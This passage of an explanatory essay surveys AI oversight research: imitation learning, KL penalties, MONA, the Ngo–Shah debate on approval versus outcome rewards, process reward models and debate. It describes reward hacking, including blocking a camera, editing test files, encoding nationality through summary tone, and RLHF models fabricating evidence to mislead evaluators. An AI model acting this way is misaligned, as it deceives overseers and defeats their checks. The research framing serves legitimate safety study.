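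Another theorem bounds the probability of a bad event when the imitator replaces the demonstrator, but the bound is very loose. With the travel agency's settings, it falls below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than a hundred trillion zeros after the decimal point. The theorem therefore protects much better against events the demonstrator would never cause than against events it would rarely cause.

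The proofs also assume that one candidate matches the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. Designers have to estimate w before they can choose α. Another assumption is that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, which would be false if, say, a supplier treated emails from an AI differently from emails from a person.

### Small errors and rare acts

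Most imitators do not ask for help, so their errors can compound. A single mistake can lead to a situation missing from the training data, where the imitator may go wrong at every remaining step. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total number of mistakes can grow as T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in situations a demonstrator would reach. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 over 100 steps, that limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if errors did not compound.

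Ross and Bagnell found a training procedure that lowers the limit to Tε, or 0.1 in this case, for tasks where the agent can more or less recover from its mistakes. Their results assume that the task restarts, so they apply to a driving agent only if it gets a new car after every crash.

Perfect copying has a different weakness, because people occasionally do terrible things. If a demonstrator would sabotage a task once in a million decisions, a faithful imitator that makes a billion decisions will do so about 1,000 times. Other people usually limit the damage one person can do, but they may find it harder to contain many copies of an imitator that all have the same opportunity to do harm at once.

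### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Developers rarely stop at imitation. A language model first learns to predict human text, and reinforcement learning then trains it to earn rewards. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers commonly penalise its distance from the original imitator, using a measure called the KL divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/β(a)]

Here π(a) is the new agent's probability of taking action a, and β(a) is the imitator's. If the new agent always takes an action that the imitator takes with probability 1 in 1,000, the penalty is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the imitator would never take that action, the penalty is infinite.

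Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that this penalty measures distance from the imitator, not from the person. In a new situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out everything the person would never do, so it gives many such actions a small probability. Reinforcement learning can then find the ones that earn reward. Simple patterns of behaviour incur especially little penalty, because once the agent has started one, the imitator gives a high probability to its continuing, so most of the penalty comes at the beginning.

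Their main theorem is about an agent that waits for a simple event that has never happened before, then pursues its reward almost perfectly. The upper limit on the penalty for this depends partly on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the goal, but not directly on how much human data the imitator learned from. More data helps only because the remaining unprecedented events take longer to describe, and that length grows extremely slowly.

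Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an openly available language model, playing both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to get cheerful replies from the student, as scored by another model, and limited the total KL penalty the teacher could accumulate in a conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum score. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, so the student also said nothing and the teacher kept receiving half the maximum score. With a limit of 10, it did this only some of the time.

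An agent that incurs a penalty of 10 can always do something the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than that of the agent with a penalty limit of 20 in 88.7% of cases. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit, even though the average penalty per word was lower.

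A silent teacher is harmless, and the experiment did not test the theorem's claim that near-perfect reward-seeking is itself simple. But it does show that an agent can incur a penalty only once for adopting a habit its demonstrators would not have had. Farquhar and colleagues object more generally to such penalties because distance from the original model is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

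Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's distance from the imitator that asks for help. That imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays within a set distance of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. They sum up the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues also expect the rule to limit how far the agent could exceed human ability.

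### One step better than the expert

Without reinforcement learning, a perfect copy performs only as well as the person it copies. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can do better and never does worse, provided that the overseer's approval equals the future reward an expert would collect from the situation an action leads to. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus what the expert would go on to earn. The proof takes four steps:

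1. The expert's expected return in a situation is the average value of the actions the expert might choose. An average cannot exceed its largest item, so the best action is worth at least as much.
2. An agent that takes the best action once and then hands over to the expert therefore earns at least as much, on average, as the expert alone.
3. The same reasoning applies in the next situation. Replacing the expert's next action with the best one cannot lower the expected total either.
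4. Repeating this to the end of the task replaces every action the expert would have taken. The agent is now following MONA's policy throughout, and its expected return is still no lower than the expert's.

Suppose an expert chooses equally often between an action worth 0.6 and one worth 0.8. The expert averages 0.7, and so does a model that imitates the expert perfectly. An agent trained with MONA takes the better action every time and scores 0.8.

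Farquhar and colleagues call this a "1-step improvement" and imitation a "0-step" one. The improvement extends only one step beyond the expert's habits. A chess sacrifice might be worth 1 with the right follow-up but only 0.3 with the expert's weaker one, so MONA will reject it for a move worth 0.8. The guarantee also needs accurate forecasts. If the overseer values the 0.6 action at 0.9, MONA will always choose it and earn less than a copy would. Like MONA's optimality result, the guarantee concerns only the measured reward.

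### How far self-play went beyond human moves

Go gives some idea of how much imitation can miss. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the human's next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. The retrained network won more than 80% of its games against the original.

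AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used the human-move network to suggest moves during its search. The retrained network generated the practice games from which AlphaGo learned to judge positions. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from self-play and beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. The successor also had a better network design, so this result overstates how much imitating humans held AlphaGo back. DeepMind therefore trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player became stronger at Go within a day of training.

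Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol, at first looked like a blunder to top players. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves assigned a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to a person playing it, so a faithful imitator would almost never play it.

### Getting more from copies

One way past the ceiling is to run imitators faster or in greater numbers. AlphaGo's human-move network took about three milliseconds to pick a move, so a search program could use its suggestions at many positions before each turn. The search chose moves for their chance of winning, so the combined program was no longer a pure imitator. Even without search, a thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 years of human work in a year. They would produce more of what people already produce, but would be unlikely to find Move 37.

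Averaging can remove mistakes that differ from person to person. Suppose many people choose between two actions, and each independently picks the better one 60% of the time. A copy of one person is right 60% of the time, the majority of three people is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. An imitator trained on all of them can get this benefit by always taking the action it predicts people are most likely to take. This would also remove many harmful acts that people rarely choose.

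*Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) found this effect in chess. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 played better than any of those players when it was restricted to its most probable moves. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Averaging cannot correct a mistake that most of the demonstrators share.

Imitative amplification tries to solve harder problems by dividing them among many imitators. As Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, a person answers questions with a model's help, the model is trained to imitate the two working together, and the cycle repeats with the newly trained model.

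Suppose each person splits a question into ten. The first model imitates one person working alone, and the second imitates a person with ten such helpers. The third imitates a person with ten helpers who each have ten of their own, which makes 111 people. If the imitation were perfect and the process repeated forever, the result would be an unlimited tree of people consulting one another. Christiano calls it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

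Hubinger hopes that all the planning in such a tree comes from people the developers have chosen and instructed. Those people could still follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose, and a model might learn something other than imitation. One version of the proposal therefore has the person inspect each new model for deception, with the previous model's help. The method's power depends on whether people can always split a task they cannot do into tasks they can. If some problems need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, amplification will not solve them.

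*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested amplification on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models learned to solve the problems without seeing the correct answers. But a simple program written to split each problem into smaller ones took the person's place, so the experiment did not test whether people can split problems this way.

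### Can an imitator learn on the job?

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that no imitator can copy the human method of getting better at something over months. He imagines training a model to imitate a program as it learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds of trial and error. The program improves by changing its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. The imitator's weights stop changing when its training ends, so to keep up it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in its temporary calculations.

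Byrnes makes the same point about language models with a thought experiment. Developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then give the trained model several textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. A person could after weeks of study, because her brain would change and the sentences would start to make sense. The model's weights stay the same as it reads. It also passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it writes, which limits how far it can build new ideas on top of other new ideas.

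One reader replied that a model can write down what its last layers have worked out and read it back in at the first layer, so the number of layers does not limit the whole chain of reasoning. The reader added that reinforcement learning might teach the model to write explanations that it can use well. Byrnes answered that the model would still have to make sense of these notes from scratch, as it would with a textbook. The reader agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought that larger ones might pass, and doubted that automating AI research would require so much new learning.

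Another reader blamed the transformer, the standard design for language models, rather than imitation itself. The formal work supports this distinction, because Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow a demonstrator's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened before, so their candidates can include a person who learns. But their general method needs far more computation than anyone has, and Byrnes is talking about models that people can build.

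The experimental evidence is thin. A reader pointed to *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a model imitated the record of another agent's learning and then seemed to learn new tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes asked whether the model ever beat the best performance in its training data. The reader had thought one of the graphs showed this but conceded that it did not. The reader still believed that the tests on new tasks showed some real learning. In December 2026, Byrnes still wrote in *My AGI safety research* that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

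Byrnes accepts that a system might keep learning if its developers repeatedly gathered new data and retrained it, but the learning would then come from that loop and not from imitation. If the loop rewards results, the agent is no longer limited to what its demonstrator would do. When a reader cited a new system as evidence that language models could teach themselves mathematics in this way, Byrnes replied that it relied on a proof checker to determine which proofs were valid, and the checker's verdict is an outcome-based signal.

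## Whether approval brings outcome optimisation back

A proof checker's verdict is an explicit signal about results. Approval can carry much of the same information implicitly, because an overseer usually approves of a step believing it will lead to a good outcome. A lender, for example, approves of a clear summary because clear summaries tend to produce sound loans. If all approval is a forecast of outcomes, training on approval may be an indirect form of outcome training.

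The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that rewarding approved means largely brings outcome optimisation back. Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, disputed this in a long written exchange with him. They agree on the mathematics but disagree about what people can judge.

### Perfect approval is a value function

Suppose an overseer knows the right goal but can score only one action at a time. Ngo points out that the best score for an action is the total reward the agent would collect by taking it and then acting as well as possible. This is the goal's optimal value function, Q*. An agent trained on these scores learns to choose the action with the highest Q*, and so does an agent trained on the reward itself over the full horizon. Both have to estimate Q*, so if long-term planning helps one of them, it helps the other. Ngo and Shah agree that short-sighted training need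 not produce short-sighted thinking.

The theorem that MONA can find an optimal policy rests on the same fact. Write V*(s′) for the most reward an agent can expect to collect from the next situation onwards. Ideal approval for an action is the expected value of V*(s′), so MONA maximises

r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)] = Q*(s, a)

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q* is optimal. Farquhar and colleagues call this standard result an "existence proof" that MONA can find the best policy for any task if the approval is good enough.

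Such approval would also be high for the first step of exploiting any loophole in the reward r. In the Camera Dropbox example, the first step of the intended solution would get an approval of 0.91 and the first step of the hack 1.81, so even an agent with a one-step horizon would learn to block the camera.

### Any approval can be turned into a reward

Ngo also runs the argument in reverse. Let A(s, a) be any approval score, however the overseer arrived at it. Some reward has A as its optimal value function, and it takes three lines to find:

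1. Optimal values satisfy Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[max Q*(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′.
2. Rearranging gives R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[max Q*(s′, a′)].
3. Putting A in place of Q* gives R(s, a) = A(s, a) − γE[max A(s′, a′)].

If γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, the equation in line 1 has only one solution for each reward. For the reward in line 3, that solution is A, so A is the reward's optimal value function. A full-horizon agent trained on this reward therefore has the same optimal behaviour as a one-step agent trained on A.

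Take the agent that emails lidar suppliers. Suppose its overseer gives an honest email 0.80 and a misleading one 0.20, even though the misleading one would win a discount and leave the agent with better options afterwards. With γ at 0.9, the matching rewards are:

| | Honest email | Misleading email |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Best approval available at the next step | 0.70 | 0.90 |
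| Matching reward | 0.80 − 0.63 = 0.17 | 0.20 − 0.81 = −0.61 |
| Matching reward plus discounted value of the next step | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The matching reward penalises the misleading email by the full advantage it gains. Nobody who wanted to reward results would choose such a reward, since the discount is the result the company wants. The equivalence shows only that approval can be written as a reward, not that approval rewards outcomes. The same conversion works for scores drawn at random, and an agent that follows random scores isn't pursuing any outcome. Commenters on Ngo's argument noted that the conversion isn't always possible if the reward may depend only on the situations an agent reaches.

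Ngo adds that the equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence its own scoring. If it can, as in the earlier example of nudging a user's tastes, he accepts that the two kinds of training diverge sharply. But he thought an agent would be very unlikely to stumble on tampering during training, and that one that tampered on purpose would already have the intentions developers need to prevent. The first claim looks weaker now that coding agents are known to delete failing tests and alter the checking code.

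### What people are able to judge

Shah accepts that perfect approval could be converted into a perfect reward, at least when there are few actions to compare. But he argues that people can supply neither, and that small mistakes are more dangerous in a reward than in approval. Most simple rewards give a capable agent reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off, so a small mistake in the reward can make a catastrophic policy the one that gets the most reward. Slightly mistaken approval is unlikely to do this, since the overseer would have to approve of the steps that lead to the catastrophe.

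Shah's example is a boat-racing agent that learned to go in circles because of how its reward was written. A person approving each action would have rejected the circling. Shah largely grants that a person giving rewards by hand would have stopped it too. His remaining claim is that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards to situations.

Ngo doubts that rewarding approved means helps once the agent has to be good at something difficult. If a supervisor approves of whatever seems likely to lead to more berries, the agent will learn to acquire whatever helps it collect berries, just as it would if rewarded for the berries themselves. Shah answers that the supervisor will disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world to get berries. Ngo replies that a supervisor who can notice this could equally well reward the agent for berries and subtract reward for the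 takeover attempt.

Another participant argued that a dangerous plan needs many separate approvals. Ngo objected that the approvals aren't independent, because the overseer judges every step by the same forecast. If a plan has 20 steps and the overseer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each one, the whole plan is approved about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If all 20 approvals depend on one mistaken belief that the overseer holds 10% of the time, the plan is approved once in ten attempts.

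Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that their disagreement is about whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences are. Ngo thinks people naturally think in terms of outcomes, and that someone overseeing an agent that invents new strategies would have to do so. Shah thinks people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person to give five others the organs they need, and he doubts that they decide this by predicting the consequences.

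Shah's observation bears on whether approval is effectively an outcome reward. The overseer in the table rates the misleading email low despite knowing that it will win a discount. To the extent that approval includes judgments like this, it is not a forecast of the company's costs. If an overseer approves of anything that seems likely to cut costs, however, their approval is effectively an outcome reward.

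Shah's other reply is that converting approval scores into rewards is inefficient. An approval score already measures how good each step was, and the conversion discards this information, so the agent has to relearn it. In the table, the one-step agent learns directly that the misleading email is worth 0.20, while the full-horizon agent receives −0.61 and must also learn what the next situation is worth. This is a good reason not to convert the scores, but it doesn't show that approval is safer.

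### A novel written one paragraph at a time

Even an honest forecast might let a long-term plan influence the overseer. Ngo imagines an agent trained to write bestselling novels, which submits one paragraph at a time, a restriction meant to stop it from manipulating its supervisor. The agent plans a good novel that also contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in that prediction and is swayed by it. The supervisor then gives the opening a slightly higher score, which reinforces planning to manipulate.

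The supervisor could predict the book less exactly, but Ngo thinks this would limit the agent's abilities too much. In a simulated rocket project, the supervisor has to know which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later to reward the agent for making them. Ngo expects engineering to depend on exact details more than persuasion does. If so, a forecast too rough to reproduce the propaganda would also be too rough to train a good engineer.

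The argument assumes that the overseer judges a step by predicting what the agent will do next. An overseer could instead predict whether the paragraph would help them finish the novel themselves. That prediction would not include the agent's propaganda, but the agent would also get no reward for setting up an ending the overseer couldn't write. Hubinger offered imitative amplification as another exception, since it scores an answer in training by how closely it matches the overseer's own. Ngo called this reasonable but did not expect the method to compete with others.

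Shah suggested that an overseer could watch the whole attempt before rating each action. Ngo answered that if a series of actions leads the overseer to overrate the final situation, the overseer will approve of every action in the series. Training will reinforce them all, as it would if the final situation had earned a high reward. Under MONA, which Shah helped design five years later, the overseer may not base approval on the observed results.

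### Six ways to construct approval

Between a pure forecast and a replay of the real result there are several intermediate arrangements. Farquhar and colleagues describe six constructions, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves an action if it would help them do so.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. This is less restrictive, because judging a plan is easier than devising and carrying one out.
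3. The overseer delegates the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the reward they obtain. The agent then has an incentive to nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the consequences. A perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary training. An imperfect one at least gives the agent no reward for exploiting features of the real world that it leaves out.
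6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer turns the final reward into approval, which amounts to ordinary training.

The researchers expect predicting the value of the agent's action to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used it.

Their own example of a prediction market shows that a forecast can lead the overseer to approve a hack, even under their rule that approval must not depend on observed results. The first three constructions seem to satisfy this rule, but that may not make them safe. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality, expect the summary to earn a high reward and bet accordingly. The overseer would see only a high price and approve the summary without knowing why traders valued it.

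Withholding the result is therefore not enough. The overseer also has to understand why an action is expected to succeed, and a market price doesn't show this. Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets among the acceptable ways to produce approval, but their warning suggests that traders should have to explain their bets in terms the overseer can check.

### The loan experiment with simulated decisions

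The researchers tested the fourth construction on the loan task, with a language model in place of the overseer. The agent still summarised each application, but this model, which stayed fixed during training, now read the summary and decided whether to lend. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary.

The agent had MONA's one-step horizon, but it quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The fixed model tended to reject applicants whose summaries sounded gloomy, whatever the reason for the tone. Swapping nationalities, as in the original experiment, confirmed that the decisions depended on nationality. When a language model rated the summaries without simulating a decision, the hack did not appear.

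The researchers give an example of this tone from an agent under ordinary training. One applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. In its summary, the agent credited her with a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that "this extremely low margin needs careful consideration".

One might expect a fixed decision-maker to help, because the agent can't agree a private code with a model that never learns. A further test shows why this wasn't enough. Farquhar and colleagues gave an agent's summaries to a fixed model and compared the reward for its decisions with the reward for the agent's own:

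learned decision advantage = (agent's reward − fixed model's reward) / agent's reward

If the agent's decisions earn 0.4 and the fixed model's earn 0.2, the advantage is 50%. The MONA agent reached about that level. Its summaries were neutral, so most of its skill was in the decision. Under ordinary training, the advantage started low and rose to a similar level, which suggests that the agent first found a tone that swayed any reader, then learned to decode its own hints better than another model could.

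Simulating the decision with a fixed model removes the incentive to develop hints that only the agent can decode, but the agent still has an incentive to sway a typical reader. Because the simulated decision's reward now goes directly to the summary, the agent can get that reward in a single step. MONA's short horizon does not prevent hacks that are rewarded within the horizon.

### Step scores computed from success rates

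Many developers already compute approval from simulated outcomes, usually under the name of process supervision. A process reward model learns to score each step of a piece of reasoning, and training one requires many labelled steps. Having people read and label the steps is slow and expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead has a model continue several times from each step and labels the step by whether those continuations reach the correct final answer.

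The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two versions of the label. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The invented figures below show how these labels can differ from a reader's judgment of the step.

| The step | Continuations that succeed, out of 8 | Hard label | Soft label |
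|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and easy to build on | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sound but hard to build on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistaken, but the model sometimes recovers | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

Both labels rank the mistaken step above a sound one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) states more generally that a logically correct step may not be more likely to lead to a correct answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a "fundamental conflict" between these labels and the purpose of process rewards, because a step's correctness is a property of the step itself.

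By Ngo's argument, a score based on how a model continues from a step is an outcome reward already spread over the steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls such a score "effectively a Q-value". It measures the step's value when that particular model writes the continuations, and this may be far from the best possible value. But if developers recompute the labels each time that model improves, repeated one-step training will move towards the policy that full-horizon training seeks. Farquhar and colleagues rule out *Math-Shepherd*'s labels as a source of approval for MONA because the labels depend on what follows the step.

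This does limited harm in school mathematics, because a right answer is most of what the developer wants. An agent that repairs software has more to exploit. Suppose 30% of its continuations from its current position pass the tests, but all of them pass once it has edited the test file. The soft label for editing the file is then 1.0, the highest possible, even though a reviewer who read the step would reject it.

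Some later methods tie step scores to outcomes more explicitly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes three of them. One learns the probability of reaching a correct answer from a partial solution, another ranks steps by their Q-values, and the third links the first invalid step to the final result. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) instead uses "process reward model" for models that judge whether each step is correct, while noting that other researchers use it for value functions. A claim that a developer uses process supervision is therefore weak evidence about safety unless the developer also explains where the labels came from.

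Labels based on reading the step can also work better than labels based on outcomes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that scorers trained on success rates typically performed and generalised worse than scorers trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. At least for finding errors in mathematics, a developer has little reason to prefer outcome-based labels except that they are inexpensive to produce.

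### When developers choose by score

Developers can also select for outcomes after training, when they decide which model to keep. For example, a team might train several models purely on approval, with no reward depending on results, and then release the one with the highest benchmark score.

If one training run in 50 produces a model that hacks the benchmark, and hacking gives the highest score, a team that releases the highest-scoring model from 10 runs has an 18% chance of releasing a hacking model. With 100 runs, the chance is 87%. This selection is much weaker than training on outcomes, because it can only pick from behaviours that approval training happened to produce and doesn't refine them. It becomes stronger if each chosen model is the starting point for the next round.

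The same thing can happen to the overseer. If the overseer is a language model, a team might revise its instructions and keep each change that raises the trained agent's benchmark score. After enough revisions, the instructions will favour whatever the benchmark rewards, including its flaws, even though the overseer never sees a result. This is a less noticeable form of the drift Ought described, in which developers gradually retrain a system's parts to improve the final answer.

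Developers of process reward models face a version of this problem in a common test called Best-of-N, where a model chooses among N solutions to a problem and gets credit if the chosen solution has the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that this test can be biased. It doesn't penalise a model for overlooking faulty reasoning before a right answer, so a team that selects models this way may end up with one that mostly judges answers, even if people labelled every step in its training data.

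Developers have to look at some results to know whether a model works. They can limit how strongly this optimises for outcomes by comparing fewer versions of the model, and by making the final choice with a careful evaluation that wasn't used in training or earlier selection.

### Measuring the effect of each construction

Farquhar and colleagues leave comparing the six constructions in a realistic setting to future work. Heath made a start in Camera Dropbox by replacing the perfect overseer with two simple models trained on sampled attempts. One predicted whether an action came from an attempt that ended as intended, and the other whether it came from a hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

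In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might have produced either competence or hacking. Heath's overseer also learned from examples already identified as hacks, which would not be available for an unforeseen hack. Heath did not test approval based on simulated outcomes.

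A more decisive experiment would use a task such as software repair, where agents are known to find multi-step hacks. Researchers would keep the agent, the task and the one-step horizon the same, and change only how the overseer decides what to approve. They would also need to measure useful work, because otherwise the least competent agent would look the safest. If Ngo is right, hacking should return as soon as the approval is informed enough to make the agent competitive. If Shah is right, at least one way of deciding approval should produce an agent that does the work well without hacking, most likely one that relies on the overseer's own forecasts. Camera Dropbox could not distinguish these predictions, because the researchers had already computed the correct solution and used it to supply the approval.

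## Whether overseers can judge methods they did not invent

The Camera Dropbox researchers knew the correct solution in advance, but few overseers will. The overseer of a very capable agent will often face steps that no person would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Training on results rewards any strategy that scores well, whether or not experts can understand it. Better tools help overseers understand more strategies, though perhaps not every strategy an agent might find. MONA instead removes the agent's incentive to use strategies that experts can't understand.

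A high score from an unfamiliar strategy can reflect either a discovery or a faulty measure, so the case for restricting an agent to approved methods depends on how common each is. Suppose that of every 10,000 unfamiliar strategies an agent might try, 10 are real discoveries, 100 exploit a fault in the measure, and the rest score badly. About 9% of the high scorers are then discoveries. An overseer who can't tell discoveries from exploits should accept all the high scorers only if a discovery does more than ten times as much good as an exploit does harm.

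With other numbers, accepting novel strategies could be the better choice. Farquhar and colleagues agree that the choice depends on how much good or harm these strategies can do and how likely training is to find the good ones and the harmful ones.

### Move 37 and the particle accelerator

AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder, and top players recognised only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have scored it poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

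But Go's rules define winning exactly, so every high-scoring strategy in the example above would be a discovery, and people could accept it without understanding it. The experts came to understand move 37 only by seeing how the game went, which overseers under MONA don't see.

Christiano describes the same problem outside games. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse such designs, they permanently give up many things the AI could do. Christiano accepted this limit for his approval-directed agent.

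Signing off on a design without understanding it amounts to judging by results, which works much less well for an accelerator than for Go. AlphaGo could lose any number of practice games without harm, but the accelerator's builders would spend years on a single attempt. Even if the machine worked, that would not show whether its design included something they would have refused had they understood it.

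Christiano and Shah hope to avoid this choice by strengthening the overseer. Christiano would use amplification, in which copies of each system help a person train the next. The person and assistants together should always be smarter than the system they are training, although the person contributes less and less. Shah told Ngo that the aim is an agent that surpasses any human but not its overseer. Such an agent could still surprise people with new strategies, as long as the assisted overseer could have come up with them.

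Shah conceded that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to judge actions by their consequences. His case against Ngo therefore depends on assisted overseers remaining more intelligent than the agents they train.

### When checking takes as long as doing

If a plan is easier to check than to produce, as a Sudoku solution is, an overseer may not need to be as inventive as the agent. The overseer can also take longer, since it can produce approval for training in advance and doesn't have to keep up with the agent in use. Farquhar and colleagues would allow approval to come from a tournament or an entire research project. The agent could also explain why its step is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely, presumably because an explanation gives the agent another way to persuade the overseer.

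Judging loses much of this advantage when the overseer has to redo the work. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reports that experts often have to work through a long solution themselves before they can spot its logical errors. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) include a problem that adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Working through it took one of the original paper's authors about a day, and the researchers estimate that, before modern AI agents existed, other experts would have needed several days. At one check a day, an overseer would take more than 14,000 years to review as many attempts as DeepSeek's model made in training.

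### People misled by trained models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can still judge a model's work after the model has been trained for human approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model to score well with a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. The researchers applied it to small language models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. They then had people evaluate outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions for each task, without telling them which were which.

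For the reading task, 35 evaluators each had three minutes per question. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the reading model once on a reward learned from people's ratings of answers and arguments, and once on a reward learned from general chatbot preferences. In a pilot study, the programming evaluators had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available.

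| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate. After the first kind of training, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The reading model had learned to cherry-pick or fabricate evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. Its faulty programs passed the evaluators' own tests.

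The overseers had no help and only three minutes, too little time for most people to read a typical passage of perhaps 3,700 words. More time would probably have reduced their errors, but today's models are far more capable than the ones in the study and might mislead people more skilfully. The study casts most doubt on the idea that seeing a model's reasoning protects an overseer. The overseers saw an argument for every answer, and training made the arguments for wrong answers more convincing.

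### Giving the overseer help

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI acts as judge. The judge shouldn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a 1,024-step calculation. They compare their results at the halfway point to find which half contains their first disagreement, then repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds, a single disputed step remains for the judge to check.

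*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal guarantees for debate model the task as a calculation that occasionally requires a person's judgment, and treat that judgment as correct by definition. The guarantees therefore address the length of an argument, but not the possibility that the judge is wrong about an unfamiliar step.

Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges do worse with consultancy when the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two methods on claims about COVID-19, using judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5%.

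A more demanding comparison is with "open consultancy", in which people question a model that gives whatever answer it thinks is right. Across the two studies with human judges in *Confirmation bias* (2025), assistance had no overall advantage over open consultancy. The researchers also knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model. They acknowledge that a highly accurate model is hard to improve on. Open consultancy works well because the model is usually right and is trying to be, but an overseer cannot assume that of an agent that may have learned to game the overseer's approval.

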